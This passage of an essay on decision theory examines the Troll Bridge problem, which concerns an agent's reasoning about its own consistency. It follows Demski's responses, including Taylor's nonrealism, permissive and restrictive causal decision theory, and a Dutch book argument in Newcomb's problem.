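Demski's 2019 exposition leaves out the argument for this case, but he had sketched it in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). There the agent uses an early, less informed stage of the market to choose a policy for using what it learns later. This handles five-and-ten and several other problems but not Troll Bridge, because the early stage also runs longer as the problems go on and eventually finds the proof, however slowly its running time grows. Demski had not checked the sketch in detail. One reader doubted it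 and suggested working through the case of a trader who holds 90% of the market's money and favors crossing. Demski expected this trader to lose everything once the proof appeared, at least if the market immediately assigned probability 1 to anything proved, but agreed that this needed checking.

An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards by trial and error and does no logical reasoning, can also fail to cross. If it starts out believing that the bridge is dangerous, it crosses only when exploring, and each time the troll blows up the bridge, which confirms the belief. But if it starts out believing that crossing is good, it crosses, gets its 10 and keeps crossing. Its failure depends on its starting beliefs, whereas the logical agent refuses to cross regardless of what it believed at first.

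A troll could defeat every reinforcement learner by also punishing any crossing that lacks a record of earlier successes, since no learner could then build up a record. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski excludes this case too, because an agent that refuses to cross a bridge that explodes every time is reasoning well. In a real Troll Bridge problem, it must seem that the agent could simply cross and be fine.

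*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is unfair for a related reason. A troll could target some feature of almost any method of balancing exploration against reward, but agents learn what causes what by experimenting. A human might also fail if the troll punished thoughts like "I feel like doing something unusual". The post makes an exception for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true, but a commenter pointed out that a troll could punish that randomness too.

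This is a good objection to versions in which the agent needs to explore and the troll punishes exploration, but it is weaker against the probabilistic version. In that version, the chicken rule never fires if the agent's logic is sound, so the troll never acts, and the agent refuses to cross even though it has lost no experiments.

### Is the reasoning wrong?

One commenter thought the logical agent's reasoning looked sane when put in plain words. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and the agent had better not cross. Demski accepted this paraphrase and agreed that the reasoning was not obviously pathological, but he did not find it obviously sane either.

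Demski compared this to chess. A player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. She then reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. She concludes that she would bungle it too if she made the move, so she decides against it. She rejects a winning move because she assumes her own incompetence while evaluating it. Demski argues that she should first judge the move by what it leads to, and only then decide whether it was a poor player's move.

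The commenter replied that such an inference can be reasonable. If a player's skill varies from day to day, a few foolish moves are evidence that she is having a bad day, and she should avoid plans that need precise play. Demski agreed, and conceded that the agent's reasoning would make sense if Troll Bridge were like that case. But he maintained the narrower claim that it is a mistake to expect bad play after a move when the only reason to think the move is bad is that same expected bad play.

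Demski thought that the proof-based agent might pass this narrower test. It has an independent reason to think that it would cross only by mistake, since it never takes risks and cannot prove that the bridge is safe. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it is willing to take risks and only the circular argument suggests that crossing is foolish. This seems right, so the probabilistic version is the one that a defender of the agent has to answer.

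Another commenter argued that the agent's conclusion is correct for an onlooker who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge. The onlooker should infer that the agent's logic has failed and expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding whether to step onto the bridge, so it should consider only what its action would cause. Demski agreed and said this was the problem he had been pointing to.

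Some defenders go further and accept that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. On their view, if its code implies that it will not cross and it crosses anyway, it has made PA inconsistent, just as a ball would if it both stopped and kept rolling. Demski did not find this absurd in principle, but he objected that the agent becomes certain the bridge will collapse, in a sense only because it thinks so, and ends up worse off. He called the question of control the crux for proof-based agents, because anyone who thinks the agent is right to believe it controls PA's consistency will also think the troll is punishing it unfairly.

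Troll Bridge may also be too hard, and any agent that reasons logically may be vulnerable to something like it. Demski finds this more plausible than the claim that the agent is reasoning well. He does not expect such trolls to be common, and uses the problem as a simple test of theories of counterfactuals.

### What the nonrealist can say

Demski raised Troll Bridge against Taylor as a further reason not to base nonrealism on material conditionals. If PA proves "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes", then that material conditional is true, and an agent that chooses by material conditionals has to accept it. If the agent then adds "I cross" to what it knows, it can validly infer that the bridge explodes. Demski argues that nearly any theory that evaluates actions this way will get Troll Bridge wrong, and he thinks Taylor's view includes one. Replacing material conditionals with ordinary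 conditional probabilities does not help, as the probabilistic agent shows.

The nonrealist also has trouble explaining what the agent got wrong. Since the agent does not cross, "if it crosses, it gets −10" and "if it crosses, it gets 10" are both true as material conditionals, and PA proves only the first. She cannot make the natural objection that the bridge would have held, because on Taylor's view there is no fact about what would have happened. She can still point out that a different program that always crosses gets 10. This comparison shows that the agent does badly, but it does not give the agent a reason to cross while it is deciding.

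Taylor granted that Troll Bridge is a problem for approaches that play chicken, and that nonrealism probably needs such an approach. She did not claim that policy-dependent source code was clearly safe either, since many ways of imagining different code, such as inserting a special case, are "stupid" in a way that a troll could punish. The nonrealist also cannot drop the chicken rule without again allowing the spurious proofs of five-and-ten, which Demski considers much more common than trolls.

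## Demski's subjective theory of counterfactuals

Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory (CDT), Demski's term for any theory with a separate notion of counterfactual, whether physical, logical or other. Demski resisted the argument for a long time because, although a CDT agent with the right counterfactuals can cross the bridge, nobody could say which logical counterfactuals were right. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes how he came to see that Eisenstat did not need to say which were right, because counterfactual beliefs could be subjective in much the way that probabilities are.

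Probability theory constrains beliefs very little. It requires the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1, but it doesn't determine how likely rain is. Demski thinks anyone trying to invent the theory would have gone wrong by first looking for the objectively correct probability of everything. On the subjective theory of counterfactuals, people who look for the one correct logical counterfactual make the same mistake. They should instead allow a wide range of counterfactual beliefs and look for the few coherence constraints that separate rational ones from irrational ones.

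### Two claims inside nonrealism

Demski recognises this idea in Taylor's nonrealism, along with a second claim that he calls the inferential theory. On this theory, an agent should work out the consequences of an action by adding the action to what it knows and seeing what follows. EDT, which conditions on the action, and proof-based decision theory, which adds it as an axiom, both work this way. Demski was surprised that Taylor combined the two claims, since they start from very different intuitions. An agent's counterfactual beliefs could be subjective without being inferred from its other beliefs.

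The inferential theory leads to the Troll Bridge problem because an agent that has proved that crossing is bad must then value crossing at −10. The Löbian proof uses this requirement to infer that, if the agent crossed anyway, either its logic had failed or the chicken rule had fired.

Demski accepts something like the inferential theory for everyday speech. On this account, "If it had rained, we would not have come" expresses a conditional probability from an earlier point of view, before the speaker knew the trip had happened. When no earlier point of view works, he suggests using that of a reasonable outsider who lacks the details. But he doesn't think this account directly helps an agent that has to choose.

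### A permissive theory

To see how little an agent needs, Demski sets out a minimal theory that he calls permissive CDT. It adds a basic counterfactual, C(A|B), to the agent's language, meaning "if B were the case, A would be the case". The agent does not calculate C(A|B) from its other beliefs. The theory has one definite axiom:

> C(A|B) and B together imply A

If the agent believes that crossing would yield 10, and it crosses, it must either get 10 or give up the belief. It can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking the action.

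The agent always takes the action with the highest counterfactual value. It has no chicken rule, because counterfactual values are defined even for actions it is sure it will not take. It never explores at random, because an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. It experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting.

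This theory blocks the step in the Troll Bridge proof from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "the agent does not cross". The agent has proved a material conditional, and no axiom requires the agent's counterfactual value for crossing to match it. The agent might still value crossing at 10 and therefore cross. Crossing would then not show that PA is inconsistent, and the troll would not blow up the bridge. The agent can no longer prove that if "crossing yields −10" is provable, then it is true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

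The theory allows the agent to cross the bridge but doesn't require it to. An agent can start out valuing crossing at −10, or believing in five-and-ten that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, without violating any axiom. Either agent could correct its belief by trying the action, but it will do so only if it thinks the experiment is worth the risk.

### A Dutch book against the two-boxer

Demski thinks the permissive theory allows too much, and illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. In his version, a small box contains $1. A big box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent can take the big box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The permissive theory is designed to allow two-boxing as a rational choice.

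Let p be the agent's probability that it will one-box. An agent that thinks in terms of physical causes treats the contents of the big box as already settled, so its counterfactual values are:

> One-boxing: 10p
>
> Two-boxing: 1 + 10p

Under a rival, logical hypothesis, the prediction varies with the choice, so one-boxing would yield 10 and two-boxing would yield 1. These are also the conditional expectations, because the predictor is never wrong.

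Suppose the agent plays many rounds and thinks one-boxing might teach it something worth about $1. The two actions then look about equally good, and the agent can't predict which it will take, so p is about ½. Its counterfactual value for two-boxing is $6, but its expectation conditional on two-boxing is $1.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Demski constructs one against any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ for an action it might take. In the Newcomb case, the bets could go as follows.

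1. Before the choice, a bookmaker offers the agent a certificate for $2. If the agent two-boxes, the certificate pays $6 minus whatever the boxes yield, and the agent owes the difference if this is negative. If the agent one-boxes, the certificate is void.
2. The agent buys it. Given that it two-boxes, it expects the boxes to yield $1 and the certificate to pay $5. It has a 50% chance of two-boxing, so the certificate is worth $2.50.
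3. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the certificate back for $1.
4. The agent sells, whichever action it takes. When it evaluates two-boxing, it uses its counterfactual value of $6, so the certificate looks worthless. If it one-boxes, the certificate is void.

The agent has lost $1 for nothing. The bookmaker used only the agent's own probabilities and expectations. If the conditional expectation were the higher of the two, the bookmaker would sell the opposite certificate.

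The argument assumes that the agent bets by its ordinary probabilities beforehand and uses counterfactuals only while choosing. It also assumes that the bets don't change what the agent is likely to do. Demski considers this second assumption normal for Dutch books, and the bookmaker can make the stakes tiny.

He also has to assume that the agent gives the action a positive probability, which is harder to defend. If the agent is certain that it will two-box, both of its expectations for two-boxing are $1. They still differ for one-boxing, but a bet on one-boxing is worth nothing to an agent that is sure it won't one-box. A defender of CDT can say that an agent who knows how it chooses will always know what it will choose. Demski answers that real agents usually lack this knowledge, and that a decision theory should give good advice even to agents that don't follow it.

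One critic pointed out that the agent may also learn more about its choice after buying the certificate. In the example, an agent that realises it is going to two-box lowers its counterfactual value for two-boxing from $6 to $1. The certificate now looks worth $5, so the agent keeps it and the bookmaker's plan fails. The Dutch book therefore works only against an agent that remains uncertain up to the moment of choice. Demski thinks agents with limited reasoning power often remain uncertain that long. In reply, he suggested a long-run version of his conclusion, in which the agent's two expectations for an action should converge if the action keeps a substantial probability until just before each decision.

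*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) makes a related case against CDT. In its first scenario, a CDT agent loses money on average through a single choice. The second scenario extends this to a Dutch book over time. Demski also targets theories with logical counterfactuals.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) suggests that CDT fails because it lets outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence its choice. This diagnosis bears more directly on the permissive theory. The paper concerns Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what someone should believe on waking if they may have woken before and forgotten it. "Thirders" and "halfers" give different answers. Together with earlier bets against halfers, the paper's bets against thirders show that followers of CDT can be Dutch-booked whichever answer they accept.

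Supporters of subjective naturalism want to exclude such outcomes from the start. They object to Leonard Savage's theory of choice because it requires an agent to rank absurd options, such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. They prefer a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent can have beliefs about its own actions and needs no preferences about anything it considers impossible. This framework does not by itself require EDT. But it does not define a value for an action that the agent is certain it will not take, and the permissive theory relies on such values to do without a chicken rule.

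### A lesson the agent never learns

Demski also complains that the permissive agent may fail to learn from experience. When p is ½, the physical hypothesis predicts $5 from one-boxing and the logical hypothesis predicts $10. If the agent one-boxes and receives $10, the logical hypothesis has made the better prediction, and one might expect the agent to favour it more.

Demski works through the case using logical induction, where the agent's beliefs are prices in a market and traders who bet badly lose influence. The logical traders have bet that one-boxing would pay $10 and that two-boxing would pay $1. After the agent one-boxes, the physical hypothesis still dominates the market. It implies that the $10 was in the big box all along, so two-boxing would have paid $11. The price of the second bet moves to 11, and because the agent did not two-box, nothing ever corrects it. The logical traders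 probably lose that money permanently.

Rounds in which the agent is sure of its choice don't help either. If it is certain that it will two-box, both hypotheses predict $1 from two-boxing and differ only on the action it doesn't take.

Demski did not prove that the physical hypothesis survives forever. A commenter described traders whose bets would leave the price for two-boxing unchanged, so the logical traders would come out ahead. Demski replied that he had only tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis would lose out, and that he would be glad if the commenter were right.

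Eisenstat once defended the agent's stubbornness. He argued that an agent that one-boxes only to gain information might suspect that the predictor rewards experiments and would leave the box empty if the agent one-boxed for the money. Demski agreed that no experiment could refute this suspicion, but he did not think this justified a learning rule that favours the physical hypothesis forever, since an agent should be able to learn the payoffs in five-and-ten by trying both actions. Eisenstat eventually accepted the Dutch book argument and gave up the permissive approach.

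### Equal in practice, different in a hypothetical

Demski therefore wants counterfactual expectations to match conditional ones, to avoid the Dutch book, but he can't simply define them as equal, because of Troll Bridge. One solution would be to make the agent respect logic less strictly, so that a proof no longer pushes its probabilities to 0 or 1. He finds this unprincipled. The agent could improve its beliefs by tying them more closely to logic, and it would then stop crossing.

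Demski's compromise requires an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree in real situations but lets them differ inside a hypothetical. For example, an agent might expect 10 from crossing and 0 from staying, both counterfactually and conditionally. The Troll Bridge proof begins by supposing that the agent has proved that crossing yields −10. Under that supposition, its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent would then still cross, and for a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge intact. The Löbian proof therefore fails, so the agent never finds it, and its conditional expectation also stays at 10. Because the two expectations never differ in a real situation, the bookmaker cannot exploit the agent.

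In this example, Demski stipulated that the two expectations agree. He wants a theory, which he calls restrictive CDT, whose constraints would make them converge as the agent learns. He expects curiosity to help. If the two expectations for an action keep differing, the agent has a reason to try it and find out which is right, provided it cares enough about the future and does not fear a disaster.

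The second condition matters because, as Demski notes in later work on updateless decision theory, an agent with unlucky starting beliefs may wrongly believe an action is catastrophic, avoid it, and so never gather the evidence that would correct the mistake. The restrictive theory would also leave counterfactual mugging unsolved, because its agent evaluates single actions after seeing the evidence.

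Demski sketches two ways to develop such a theory. The first is to add axioms to the permissive theory that are strong enough for the agent to learn the logical hypothesis in Newcomb's problem but too weak to bring back the Troll Bridge proof. The tempting axiom that C(A|B) must hold whenever B provably implies A would not work, because a proof that crossing is bad would again stop the agent from crossing.

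The second route starts from conditional bets. An ordinary conditional probability comes from the ratio formula:

> P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Once the agent proves that crossing leads to an explosion, "I cross and the bridge holds" has probability 0, so the ratio that defines the conditional probability of the bridge holding given crossing is also 0. Demski would replace this ratio with a basic contract on A given B, which pays out if A and B are both true and gives a refund if B is false. The market would price the contract directly, and a proof that B implies A would not determine the price. A trader who relied on the proof that crossing is bad would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge exploded.

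Refunds would also help in Newcomb's problem. When the agent one-boxes, all bets on two-boxing are refunded, so the logical traders keep their winnings from one-boxing and lose nothing on two-boxing. However, a bet on an action the agent never takes is always refunded, so the agent learns nothing from its price. Demski therefore expects this version to need a chicken rule. He thinks it could still pass Troll Bridge, since an agent that crossed might have done so because the contracts favoured crossing.

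Demski would give up the ratio formula for conditional probability even when P(B) is positive. Philosophers have questioned the formula as a definition because it is undefined when P(B) is 0, but as far as he knows, they still accept it wherever P(B) is positive. He later described a version of his proposal in which traders cannot separate the bet on A and B from the refund, and admitted that it "sounds like a huge hack".

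Demski had built neither version. He wrote that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out", but thought these directions had a high chance of basically solving the problem. One reader later outlined a theory of logical counterfactuals that was meant to let an agent cross the bridge and avoid the Dutch book, but it was not fully formal and had no account of learning.

### Could a troll punish the compromise?

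The troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll punishes everyone who doesn't decide as EDT does, and EDT does not cross. Nobody should cross such a bridge, so there is no dilemma.

This reply is correct but less reassuring than it sounds. Under the new rule, an agent that had proved that crossing is bad could cross only with mismatched expectations or through a chicken rule, and the troll could punish both. The Löbian argument then works again. Crossing really is dangerous for such an agent, but the danger comes from the same kind of self-fulfilling proof as before. A critic could fairly say that Demski has ruled out the version of the problem his theory can't solve.

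A commenter proposed another troll, aimed at whatever system the agent uses for counterfactual reasoning. If that system works like PA, the troll can blow up the bridge when the system is inconsistent, and the original proof works inside it too. To block the proof, the system must lack some rule that PA has. But if we knew which rule to drop, we could use the weaker logic for everything and would not need a separate system for counterfactuals.

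Demski answered that he wants counterfactuals to obey very few rules, so the system would be too weak for the proof. He agreed, though, that an agent might still be vulnerable if it came to believe a PA-like logic strongly enough or started with the wrong beliefs. He said he was making the definition of a rational agent broad enough to allow crossing, and that he had no proposal for ruling out the agents that refuse.

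Even the permissive theory's one axiom lets logic constrain counterfactuals somewhat. If the agent has proved that crossing yields −10, the axiom implies that "I cross" and "crossing would yield 10" can't both be true. An agent that fully respects logic must give the two statements probabilities that add up to at most 1, so the more certain it is that it will cross, the less it can expect to gain by crossing. This does not restore the original proof, since an agent that is unsure of its choice might still cross because crossing looks good. But any further axiom could tie counterfactuals more closely to logic, and Demski left open which axioms are compatible with passing Troll Bridge.

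The commenter also doubted that learning could fill the gap. If we can't find a mistake in the Troll Bridge reasoning, an agent that learns to reason in the ways we approve of should learn that reasoning too. Demski's best candidate for the mistake is the step from "I will not both cross and be safe" to a low value for crossing. The commenter replied that the argument could be rewritten with counterfactual conditionals throughout, leaving no such step to reject. Demski can still stipulate that counterfactuals don't follow proofs in this way, but without a worked-out system, he can't show that this is compatible with the rest of an agent's reasoning.

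Demski finds it plausible that ordinary reinforcement learners would cross the bridge without any of this, as would agents based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for worlds too complex for the agent to model fully. Such agents could discard any model of the world that kept them off the bridge. He does not claim that an agent is defective if it fails to respect logic, and he knows of no decision problem that it would get wrong for that reason. But he expects a highly capable learner to reason logically somewhere inside, even if its designers never programmed it to, and he still wants to know how that reasoning avoids the Löbian proof.
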